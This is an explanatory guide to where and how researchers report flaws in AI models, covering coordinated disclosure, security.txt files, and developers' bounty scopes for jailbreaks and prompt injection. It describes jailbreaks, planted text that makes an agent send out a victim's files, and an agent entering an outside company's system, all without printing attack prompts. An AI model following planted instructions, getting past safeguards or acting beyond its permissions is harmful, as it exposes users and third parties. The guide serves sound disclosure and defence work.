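# Where to report a flaw in an AI model: the security contacts and bug bounty pages of AI developers

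## Why it is hard to know where to report an AI flaw

Companies that build AI models take reports of flaws through email addresses, web forms, feedback buttons inside the product, and programmes that pay for findings. Most of these channels come from software security, where outsiders have reported security flaws to companies for more than thirty years. The established practice there is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately and the company gets time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. AI flaws fit this practice poorly in some ways, and a person who finds one often cannot tell which company, team or form should receive the report.

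Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it works on three companies' models. One company pays for jailbreaks, but only from people it has accepted and who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Another excludes jailbreaks from its security programme but provides an email address for reporting them. The third offers only a thumbs-down button under the model's answer, with no room to describe the method. Posting the jailbreak on social media would alert all three companies within hours, but it would also expose the method to people who might misuse it.

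*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an attempt to report a jailbreak to SpaceXAI (then xAI). In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed the company screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account of a single case, and someone may still have read the email. But the problem isn't limited to one developer. In *FLARE-AI*, the paper behind an open-source reporting tool, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recall that researchers came to them several times with flaws affecting more than one developer and asked where to report them. Often the answer was several places, each with its own form.

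### How coordinated disclosure works

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the stages of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The person who discovers a problem, or someone acting for them, reports it privately to the company that made the product. If the company is hard to reach, they can instead report it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes reports between finders and companies. The company checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against everything else waiting for attention, which security staff call triage. It then develops and tests a fix. The parties publish the problem together with its remedy, and whoever runs the product installs the fix. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can install the fix for every user at once, but people who have downloaded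 a model each have to install it themselves.

The embargo is the time between the private report and publication. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It moves the date for active attacks, unusually serious threats or fixes that require changes to a technical standard. Some researchers allow 90 days. When Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that they could extract training data from ChatGPT, they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites this case as an example of the process working for a language model.

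A longer embargo is not necessarily safer. An attacker may find the same flaw independently while everyone waits, and each extra party to the secret makes a leak more likely, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners.

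The practice grew out of a breakdown in communication. On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, crippled the network that preceded today's internet. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, led the response and then recommended a permanent team. The Computer Emergency Response Team started at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November. A good part of what it went on to build was a contact list. Richard Pethia, its director from 1988, later counted "fast, secure channels into about 800 software development organizations".

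A company has little reason to hurry over a private report with no deadline. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would start publishing every report within 45 days (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). By 2017, when CERT/CC published the first edition of its guide, the US Justice Department had written legal guidelines for organisations that wanted to receive reports, according to CyberScoop.

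### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

The terms for AI flaws also come from software security, and people use them loosely. The differences between the terms matter because a company may accept reports of one kind of problem and reject reports of another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy; the broadest term | An image generator whose maker promises balanced results draws nearly every doctor as a man |
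| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | A fault in a chat service lets one customer open another customer's conversations |
| Incident | A real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation | A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the user follows it and falls ill |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards; a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests | A user words a request so that a model gives weapon-making instructions it would normally refuse |
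| Prompt injection | Text that a third party plants to make a model act against the person using it | An email carries hidden instructions, and the assistant reading the inbox forwards its owner's private messages to a stranger |

CERT/CC defines a software vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in almost the same words, but widen the policy to cover safety and other undesirable effects. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, uses the narrowest definition of the three, a weakness whose exploitation damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

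A jailbreak is hard to fit into that last definition. An attacker can exploit it, so it is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. But when a model outputs weapon instructions, no data has leaked, nothing in the system has changed and the service is still running. A security analyst can honestly say that the report belongs to someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes, which cover problems such as stolen company data and broken logins.

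### Addresses, policies, bounties and contracts

A company's instructions for reporting flaws can range from a single line to a legal agreement. A contact address alone tells someone who finds a flaw only where to write. Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that an ordinary company mailbox does not support anonymous reports, continued discussion while the company reproduces the problem, or orderly triage.

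A vulnerability disclosure policy sets the terms for reporting a flaw. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, CISA's 2020 order to US civilian federal agencies, requires each policy to state which systems are in scope, what testing is allowed, where to send a report and how soon to expect an acknowledgement. An agency may ask the finder to keep quiet about the flaw only for a "reasonably time-limited response period". The directive does not require agencies to pay for reports.

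A bug bounty is a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. The money attracts people who would not otherwise have looked, but CISA notes that it can also attract more poor reports. Some bounties are open to everyone, while others are open only to researchers the company selects.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the signer from sharing certain information. Unlike an embargo, it may have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic attach NDAs to their bounties for jailbreaks that produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons content, and that Anthropic's terms extend to problems it has already fixed. They concede that there is a case for some secrecy, since a jailbreak that gets out before the fix could do serious harm. One can go further than they do and easily defend a permanent ban on sharing the model's actual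 output, because instructions for a weapon are as dangerous after the fix as before it, whereas a software exploit loses most of its value once everyone has patched. It is much harder to justify keeping the bare fact that a jailbreak existed secret for ever, or requiring a finder to get permission before warning a second company whose model has the same problem. CISA and its partners advise software suppliers against blanket restrictions of this kind.

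Researchers also face legal risk. Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. CISA's sample wording treats such research as authorised, which matters under American anti-hacking laws, and commits the company to making that authorisation known if a third party sues, though it cannot prevent the lawsuit. Testing whether an AI model will produce harmful output usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and if the safe harbour is part of a security policy that excludes jailbreaks, the researcher may have no protection.

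In 2020, CISA listed three reasons why people who find a problem fail to report it properly: they cannot tell where to send it, they doubt that anyone will fix it, or they fear a lawsuit. A published address solves only the first problem. A good policy can also reduce the doubt and the fear, at least in principle, by promising a reply within a set time and a safe harbour from legal action.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

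A language model generally picks its words partly by chance, so one prompt can bring nine refusals and then a dangerous answer, whereas a bug in a login page usually either lets an intruder in or doesn't. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an analyst who tries it twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) and may close the report. A million attempts by the public would still produce around 20,000 harmful answers. This is why Longpre and Appel want reports about a model's output to state how often that output appears.

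Chance also makes it harder to tell which flaws deserve a report. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so its maker learns almost nothing from one missed message, and even thousands may require only more training data. An easy method for getting past the filter is more serious, and some outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once. A finder outside the company rarely knows which behaviours the company considers serious enough to report.

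AI flaws are also repaired differently. A programmer can often fix a conventional bug by changing a few lines, whereas a model may need retraining, a new architecture or a narrower purpose, and the old behaviour can return in the next version. Google says it handles jailbreaks outside its disclosure programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions can be right, because blocking a known attack is a smaller job than making a model robust. This fits with research by one of the two, which found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Blocking one of those is worth doing, but it may not settle when an embargo should end, because an embargo assumes that the company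 can at some point call the problem fixed.

Longpre and Appel observe that a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in similar systems too. Of the differences from conventional software, this one causes the most trouble for the researcher with three companies to tell. Conventional products also share flaws, but typically because they contain the same component, and a coordinator can trace who uses it. A jailbreak can carry over between rival models with no such component to trace. The company that hears first does not pass the report on by default, so Longpre and colleagues find that the finder has to tell the others. Publishing after only one developer has fixed its model exposes the rest, but telling them all beforehand means more people know about the flaw before it is public. A coordinator should handle this, and CERT/CC now takes AI cases, but Longpre and colleagues find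 that AI researchers are less aware of such bodies than software security experts are.

### Proposals to widen disclosure beyond security

Security specialists saw the mismatch early. Spring and Householder (2021), both at CERT/CC, worked through a thought experiment about what would change, from discovery to response, if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers like other vulnerabilities. Few real cases had been recorded, and by 2024 Cattell and colleagues could point to two machine-learning entries that the CVE catalogue's managers had recognised. CERT/CC had published a note about a bypass of the Cylance malware detector, but the bypass had no CVE number.

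Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a parallel system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, to handle problems such as bias that no security definition covers. They defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in the developer's documentation. Each developer would publish an extended model card describing what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the developer does not plan to fix soon. Someone who found a flaw would submit sample inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced, and the developer would check whether the samples supported the claim and whether the behaviour contradicted the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine the developer's confidential data, which matters when only the developer can otherwise verify the problem. Accepted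 samples would be stored for automatic retesting in case the flaw came back.

The scheme's weak point is its reliance on the model card, because a developer that promises little there has few flaws by this definition. The three authors describe the card for one Mistral base model as too sparse for the process to work. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a widespread use of a model into scope even if its developer had never listed it. They planned to try the whole scheme, including the panel, at DEF CON 32, the 2024 edition of a large hacker conference.

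In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute said that new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help with bypassed safeguards much as disclosure helps with ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that developers, rather than independent reviewers, still graded the severity of jailbreaks, often against unpublished criteria.

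## How a researcher finds and checks the right contact

Suppose an airline's chatbot shows one passenger another passenger's booking. A software firm may have built the chatbot for the airline, using a language model from another company and servers run by yet another. Perhaps only one of these companies can fix the problem, so the researcher first works out which one controls the faulty part, then looks for its contact address.

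1. Work out who controls the faulty part. Trying the same request in the model developer's own product helps, if the developer's rules allow the test. If the model misbehaves there too, the developer needs the report. If the problem appears only in the airline's chatbot, it probably comes from the instructions, data or tools that the application maker added. The misdirected booking is almost certainly of this kind, since a language model has no access to bookings until someone connects it to them. A cloud host is the likelier recipient when one of its customers can reach another's servers. Because a model's answers vary by chance, a single failed attempt to reproduce the problem settles nothing.
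2. Open the company's security.txt, a plain text file that states where to report security problems. It normally sits in a folder called /.well-known/ on the company's website, though some companies keep it at the top level.
3. Follow the link in the file to the vulnerability disclosure policy. If there is no file, search for the company's name together with "vulnerability disclosure".
4. Read the scope before writing anything, and the exclusions first, because a security team may simply close a report that falls outside them.
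5. If the policy excludes harmful model behaviour, look for a separate safety address. It may be in the usage policy, on a help page or further down the security.txt file.
6. If nobody answers, turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which may have contacts that a lone researcher lacks. The researchers who broke Wi-Fi encryption in 2017 started with at least six affected vendors, and the list grew to 84 with CERT/CC's help, according to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*

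### What a security.txt file contains

The older convention was to write to "security@" followed by the company's domain, which gave the company nowhere to state its rules. *RFC 9116*, by Foudil and Shafranovich, defines a richer format that both people and programs can read. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it in April 2022 as an informational document, so adoption is voluntary. Only the Contact and Expires fields are compulsory.

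| Part of the file | What it holds | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Email addresses, phone numbers or web pages, with the preferred one first | Reports that end up in a general inbox or nowhere |
| Expires | The date after which nobody should rely on the file, ideally less than a year ahead | Reports sent to an address that the company has abandoned |
| Canonical | The web address or addresses where the genuine file belongs | A copy of the file on someone else's site |
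| Encryption | A link to a public key, with which anyone can scramble a message that only the key's owner can read | Outsiders reading the report on its way |
| Policy | A link to the vulnerability disclosure policy | Testing or reporting outside the company's rules |
| Digital signature | A code computed from the file's text with the company's private key | Changes to the file by someone without that key |

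An attacker who takes over a company's website can replace the Contact line and collect reports of unfixed flaws. A researcher who has the company's genuine public key can detect the change by checking the signature, because the attacker doesn't have the private key. The attacker could sign the false file with a new key and link to that one instead, so the researcher needs to get the genuine key from somewhere else, such as earlier correspondence. Foudil and Shafranovich leave this check to the researcher. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a file is in the right place, since anyone can copy a signed file to another site with the signature intact. The researcher should therefore not trust a file if its Canonical line omits the address where they found it.

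The file covers only the domain it came from, not its subdomains, although a company may extend it to its products. Permission to test has to come from the company's policy, not from the file. Foudil and Shafranovich advise against relying on the file to report a break-in, because the intruder may have altered it.

### Two files, from OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's file, as it stood on 14 November 2025, listed the company's page on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies, as its first contact and disclosure@openai.com as its second. The file linked to OpenAI's disclosure policy and an encryption key, gave its own canonical address, and was signed. It had no Expires line, although the standard requires one. The signature was dated 14 March 2025, so a reader could tell how old the file was but not how long OpenAI meant it to last.

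The file doesn't mention jailbreaks or harmful output, so a researcher reporting either has to check the policy. OpenAI's help centre directs people to the same policy for the scope, permission to test and secure communication, so researchers can use the help centre as a second confirmation. In June 2026 OpenAI's disclosure page also offered an encrypted route for reporting security incidents, separate from the bug bounty. Anyone who uses this route must share the information "unconditionally", which seems to rule out agreeing a publication date first.

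xAI, now SpaceXAI, had a very different file on 12 February 2026. It had a single Contact line, vulnerabilities@x.ai, and an expiry date of 7 June 2026. Further down, in ordinary prose, the company asked people to send model safety problems, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, to safety@x.ai. Conventional security vulnerabilities were to go to the first address or to the company's page on HackerOne, another bounty platform. A program that reads only the Contact line would therefore send a jailbreak to the wrong team, and so might a person in a hurry. Guessing would be no better. The company replies from security@x.ai but asks people not to write to that address.

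The xAI file also departs from the standard in ways that make it harder to check. It has no signature. Its prose lacks the # sign that marks a comment, so a strict program may reject the whole file. Its Canonical line lists only the top-level location, so by the standard's rule a researcher should not trust a copy fetched from the /.well-known/ folder. These are probably mistakes rather than signs of tampering, but a researcher can't confirm that from the file alone. The expiry date matters more in practice. Anyone writing after 7 June 2026 should check the current file for a later date. If the date hasn't changed, the researcher should confirm the contact address on another of the company's pages before using it.

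### How common the file is, and how often it is wrong

Most websites have no security.txt file. *Who You Gonna Call?* (Poteat and Li, 2021) checked the 100,000 most popular sites about once a week for the 15 months to April 2021. Between 11% and 16% of the top 100 had a file, compared with 3–4% of the top 10,000 and about 1% of the full list. Of the 7,506 domains where the study found a file, 18% kept it only at the top level. Just 128 (1.7%) gave an expiry date, but the format was still a draft and earlier versions had made the date optional.

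Signatures were nearly as rare. Poteat and Li found them on 185 domains and could verify 125 with the key linked in the file. They also found that 14% of sites changed their file over 15 months, and about a third of those edits altered the contact details. Roughly one site in twenty therefore changed its contact, which is a good reason to open the file again instead of reusing an address from an old email. Another 5% of sites stayed online but removed the file, perhaps because it had brought them spam or poor reports.

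Findlay and Abdou searched the top million sites in late 2021 and found valid security.txt files on 4,864 of them, or 0.49% (*Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification*, 2022). They counted a file as valid if it met any version of the draft, and only 11.5% met the newest. Fifty-six files gave security@example.com as the contact, a placeholder copied from the instructions. A few had expiry dates in 2099 or 2222, too far off to show whether the contact is still current.

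Adoption has grown since then, but from a very low base. *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025), by URIports, which sells website monitoring, puts adoption at 1.25% of the top million websites, up from 0.7% in April 2024. Only 44% of the newer files met the standard. The maintainer of libexpat, a widely used software component, checked 50 companies that build it into hardware and found that 39 had no file, according to *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025*. The year before, the maintainer had tried to warn companies about a security problem and never found a contact for at least one of them.

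Large companies can adopt security.txt much faster. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, followed the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index, the DAX. Ten had a security.txt file in spring 2023, and 35 had one in January 2025. New European Union security laws were on the way, and two of the eight companies that answered the survey gave legal compliance as a reason for accepting outside reports. Neef and colleagues had also written to all 40 companies in 2023 and can't rule out that their questions prompted some of the files. Major AI developers are more like DAX companies than like small websites, so a researcher has a fair chance of finding a file.

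### Do messages reach anyone, and do they lead to fixes?

Security researchers have tested vulnerability reporting on a large scale, mostly by emailing the owners of vulnerable websites and then checking for repairs. *Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes a trial from early 2016 that randomly divided 44,790 vulnerable sites into five equal groups. Four groups each received notices through a different channel, with reminders after two and four weeks, and the fifth received nothing. Most of the sites had known flaws in the publishing software WordPress, for which updates already existed. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported to the owners.

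| Who received the notice | Sites with known WordPress flaws fixed | Sites with unreported flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed addresses, such as security@ and info@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The contact in the domain's registration record | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Coordinators, mainly national response teams | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Many WordPress site owners were updating their software with or without a notice, so those figures are less discouraging than they look. The unreported flaws are closer to a newly found jailbreak, and a notice made their repair several times more likely. The ranking of the channels is less meaningful because each of those groups had only 185 sites and no channel did significantly better than all the others. One repair to a shared script also fixed nine sites at once, none of them in the group that received no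 notice.

Delivery was the main obstacle. Stock and colleagues could confirm that 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%) reached someone. When a site's owner read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. Every message bounced for half the WordPress domains in the guessed-address group.

Other campaigns had similar trouble. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified the operators of networks with exposed industrial control systems, missing firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Detailed messages sent directly to the registered contact worked best, but most recipients did nothing, and repeat notices didn't help. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos put that campaign's fix rate at 18% at most. For *Didn't You Hear Me?*, a 2018 follow-up, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 103,819 emails about 20,602 domains. Owners fixed 17% of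 the WordPress flaws and 24% of a second kind.

In the email campaigns that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos reviewed, fix rates usually ranged from 2% to about 30%. In one 2021 campaign about a privacy setting, 76% of sites contacted by paper letter fixed the problem, compared with 34% of those contacted by email. Letters aren't reliable, though. Neef and colleagues mailed their questionnaire to 29 German companies and got one completed copy back.

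Finding the party that controls a shared component can matter more than choosing between email and post. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) examined domain-name servers that accepted unauthorised changes. An indirect approach to notification led to fixes for 54% of the servers but 98% of the domains that depended on them, which suggests that a few operators were responsible for most of the domains. Similarly, if thousands of applications use a flawed model and its developer can fix the flaw for all of them, reporting it to the developer would be faster than telling each application maker.

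None of this tests security.txt itself. The 2016 trials came before the file was first proposed in 2017, and relied on guessed addresses, registration records and intermediaries. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos also distinguish notifying thousands of owners about a known problem from telling a vendor about a new one, which is usually what a person reporting an AI flaw is doing. The low repair rates are therefore weak evidence of how a large AI developer will respond. Guessed addresses, however, are probably unreliable for AI developers too. When Neef and colleagues could find no security contact for a company in 2023, they tried its security@ address, and 12 of 26 such messages bounced. They had found ten real security addresses on company websites or in security.txt files, and four of those teams completed the questionnaire. This is the closest available evidence here to a direct comparison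 of guessed and published addresses, but the numbers are tiny and answering a survey isn't the same as fixing a flaw.

### Checking the contact and writing the first message

A false contact is worse than a missing one, because the researcher may send details of an unfixed flaw to a stranger. Foudil and Shafranovich say that having no security.txt file may be preferable to having a stale one. The researcher should start from the company's known domain over an encrypted connection, and watch for redirects to a domain the company doesn't own. The researcher should then check the file's expiry date, Canonical line and any signature, and look for the same address elsewhere, such as in the disclosure policy or on a help page. Some organisations also publish a security contact in their domain-name records. An archived copy of the file helps too, since a contact that changed last week deserves more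 suspicion than one that has been the same for a year.

If the sources disagree, or only one of them gives the address, the researcher can still write, provided the message contains nothing that would help an attacker. The researcher can name the product and model version, describe the kind of flaw in general terms, and say how serious it looks and how often it occurs. They should also ask the recipient to confirm that they handle such reports and to send an encryption key. They should leave out the prompt that triggers the behaviour, the harmful output, and any personal data that the flaw exposed.

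In several of the campaigns that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos reviewed, researchers sent a short notice and kept the technical details on a web page that opened only with a code from the message. This limited the damage if the notice reached the wrong person. Plain text worked better than logos and formatting, which can trigger spam filters and make a message look like phishing.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that full details in the first message worked best. But their notices concerned well-known kinds of weakness, where a leak would have told attackers little that they couldn't find by scanning. A leak of a new universal jailbreak could tell them much more. But a message that claims a serious flaw without giving specifics looks much like the spam that security teams delete every day. The researcher has little reason to withhold technical details once the recipient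 has confirmed who they are, or if the company takes reports through a bounty page that its own policy links to. xAI, for example, wants enough detail in a report for its staff to verify the problem without follow-up questions.

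## Which kind of flaw belongs in which channel

A researcher who has found the right company still has to choose among its channels. A developer may have a security team, a safety mailbox and a feedback button, and the staff behind one don't always forward reports meant for another. In most cases, five questions are enough to identify the right channel. It helps to ask them in order, because a yes to either of the first two can override the answers to later questions.

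1. Is the evidence itself illegal to hold? If so, the researcher should stop testing, keep no copies and go to the hotline or authority that handles such material.
2. Has harm already happened? If so, this is an incident, and the victims need to know as soon as the developer does.
3. Does the flaw break a security property? It does if it lets someone read another customer's data or act through another customer's account. Such flaws go to the security channel.
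4. Could it harm anyone besides the person typing? If it could, but breaks no security property, it belongs in the safety channel. If it couldn't, the feedback button is usually enough.
5. Can somebody else reproduce it? The answer rarely changes the destination, but it often decides whether the company accepts the report.

Developers' rules depend heavily on whether the flaw affects another person. In early 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered attacks that changed a victim's account but excluded false or forbidden content that users generated in their own session. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without the victim clicking anything, and as important if the victim has to click. It assesses harmful content separately, as in or out of scope, with no severity rating.

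Flaws in AI models can be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models answer differently, and later tuning can make a flaw disappear and come back. When an attempt fails, the staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the flaw appears once in a hundred tries. OpenAI (2026) requires attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least half the time, which makes them much easier to confirm.

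### Six cases

| Flaw | Where to report it | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| One customer can read another's conversations | Security channel | It exposes another user's data |
| Planted text makes an agent send out a victim's files | Security channel, unless the developer lists prompt injection under safety | An attacker gets someone else's data |
| A universal jailbreak produces instructions for biological weapons | Safety channel, or a specialised bounty that accepts the researcher | The potential victims are outside the conversation |
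| A chatbot gives one offensive answer | Feedback button | Only the user saw it |
| A model generates child sexual abuse material | National hotline and the product's abuse-reporting form | The evidence is illegal to hold |
| An AI agent has entered an outside company's system | That company's security contact and the agent developer's security channel | Harm may already be under way |

The need to reproduce a leak between accounts conflicts with the duty to leave other people's data alone. Under a 2024 version of OpenAI's bounty rules, anyone who came across such data had to stop testing, report it at once and delete all copies. A researcher can sometimes avoid this conflict by opening two accounts, putting an invented phrase into one and checking whether it appears in the other. This also helps to rule out a hallucination, since a model can make up a convincing customer record. If the leak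 appeared only once, the exact time and account name can help the company look for it in its logs.

OpenAI's 50% threshold can exclude a serious prompt injection flaw. If planted text works 10% of the time and an attacker emails it to a thousand people whose agents read their mail, about a hundred of them would lose files. The researcher should still report the flaw, with the measured success rate and an estimate of how many people an attacker could reach. OpenAI puts this kind of attack under its safety bounty rather than its security bounty, though its staff may move reports between the two.

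Whether a developer accepts a report can depend as much on how the flaw is described as on the flaw itself. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's programme excludes prompt injections but pays for attacks that modify a victim's account or leak sensitive data without approval. Planted text that made an assistant delete a victim's files would seem to fit both categories. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, similarly found that AI vendors' policies accept flaws described by the security goal they violate far more readily than flaws described as jailbreaks or hallucinations. A report should therefore open with what an attacker can do to someone else, and then name the technique.

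A biological weapons jailbreak breaks no security property, and the only person in the conversation is the one who wants the instructions. A company that counts only harm within the session will rank it with a jailbreak that produces a rude joke, while one that considers who might die later will rank it near the top. Microsoft lists such content as a safety concern if it reveals information that isn't readily available to the public. A feedback button is the wrong place for this report because it has no room for the method, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found with Google's. They also argue that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty program, or won't sign its confidentiality terms, has no safe way to give a developer the details. Such a researcher can still send the safety address a first message without the prompt or the output, and turn to a coordinator if nobody replies.

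The in-product button works well for a single offensive answer. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) says that Google wants content complaints sent through its products because the button records the model version and the user's context, which staff need to diagnose the behaviour. An emailed screenshot usually lacks both. But if the same insult appears whenever a user mentions a particular religion, the pattern affects many people, and the researcher should send a set of examples to the safety channel.

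A researcher who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material must not run the prompt again to confirm the result, or attach the image to a report, as they usually would for other flaws. Microsoft's security team says it can't accept these reports, and directs people to the reporting feature in the product or to a separate Report a Concern form. In the United States, the main place to report the material is the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received about 36.2 million reports in 2023, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026). The report should include the product, the time, and the fact that a model made the image. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that platforms pass on what they find without systematically checking whether AI made it, which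 leaves that task to NCMEC and the police.

No US federal law protects companies or researchers who test models for child sexual abuse material, even in good faith, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Stanford report found that legal risk holds back AI companies' own testing. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states to create a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work. The law also differs between countries. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a divide between the United States and Britain, so researchers elsewhere should check their local rules and use their local hotline.

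When an agent has broken into an outside company's system, the researcher should tell that company first, because it can lock the agent out and check what it touched. OpenAI accepts reports of its agents taking harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material, but its announcement of the programme doesn't cover who tells the outside company. A bounty's confidentiality rule could delay that warning. OpenAI's 2024 rules required researchers to keep vulnerability details secret until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Leaving a company unaware of an intruder for that long would be hard to defend. The researcher can tell the outside company when the agent got in, which accounts it used and which files it opened, and send the explanation of why the agent misbehaved only to the agent's developer. They shouldn't enter the system to check these details, since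 nobody has given them permission to be there.

### The case for keeping jailbreaks out of bounties

Developers that exclude jailbreaks mostly argue that a bug bounty is the wrong way to handle them, whether or not they count as vulnerabilities. Brown and Jaycox write that Google excludes them because a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, jailbreaks are hard to tell apart, and there may be infinitely many of them, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible. OpenAI argued in 2024 that model safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

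The argument about the user's own session is sound for bad language and for facts anyone could find with a search engine. It fails for weapons, because the user is then the attacker. It also fails when the model can act. Microsoft (2024) says that a jailbreak's severity should depend only on its consequences. A jailbreak that sets off automated actions is more serious than one that shows harmful text to a single user.

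Anthropic has drafted a scale that applies this idea to jailbreaks for cyberattacks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, scoring stops at level 0. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak is level 0. A company that can make this distinction can avoid being overwhelmed by trivial jailbreak reports without excluding all jailbreaks.

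Google's difficulty in telling jailbreaks apart is a problem for a programme that pays only the first person to report each flaw. Two researchers may submit prompts with no words in common that exploit the same weakness, and someone has to decide whether to pay once or twice. A channel that pays nothing avoids this problem. It can accept both reports, and the second may show how far the weakness extends. OpenAI's 2024 rules made roughly this distinction, barring jailbreaks from the bounty and linking to a separate form for them.

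The claim that full mitigation may be infeasible is harder to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class, and an experiment in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) supports this. The researchers took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write a thousand variations on each kind, and trained a filter on these variations to screen requests before they reached the main model. Of every 1,000 attacks of the same kinds that would previously have succeeded, about 4 still got through. For altered versions that the filter had never seen, about 64 in every 1,000 did. The filter turned away only slightly more harmless requests than before.

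The models were from 2024, and the altered attacks came from a prepared set, whereas a real attacker can keep probing the new filter until something works. A more recent case supports the same conclusion, though. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the US government's response led Anthropic to take the model offline. Eighteen days later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests, a side effect that software patches don't normally have. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

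*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how quickly the balance between attack and defence can shift. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak for one of its defences. In April, after a stronger attack method appeared, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' systems, so the results don't show the same defence failing over time, but no developer can count on one round of repairs to last.

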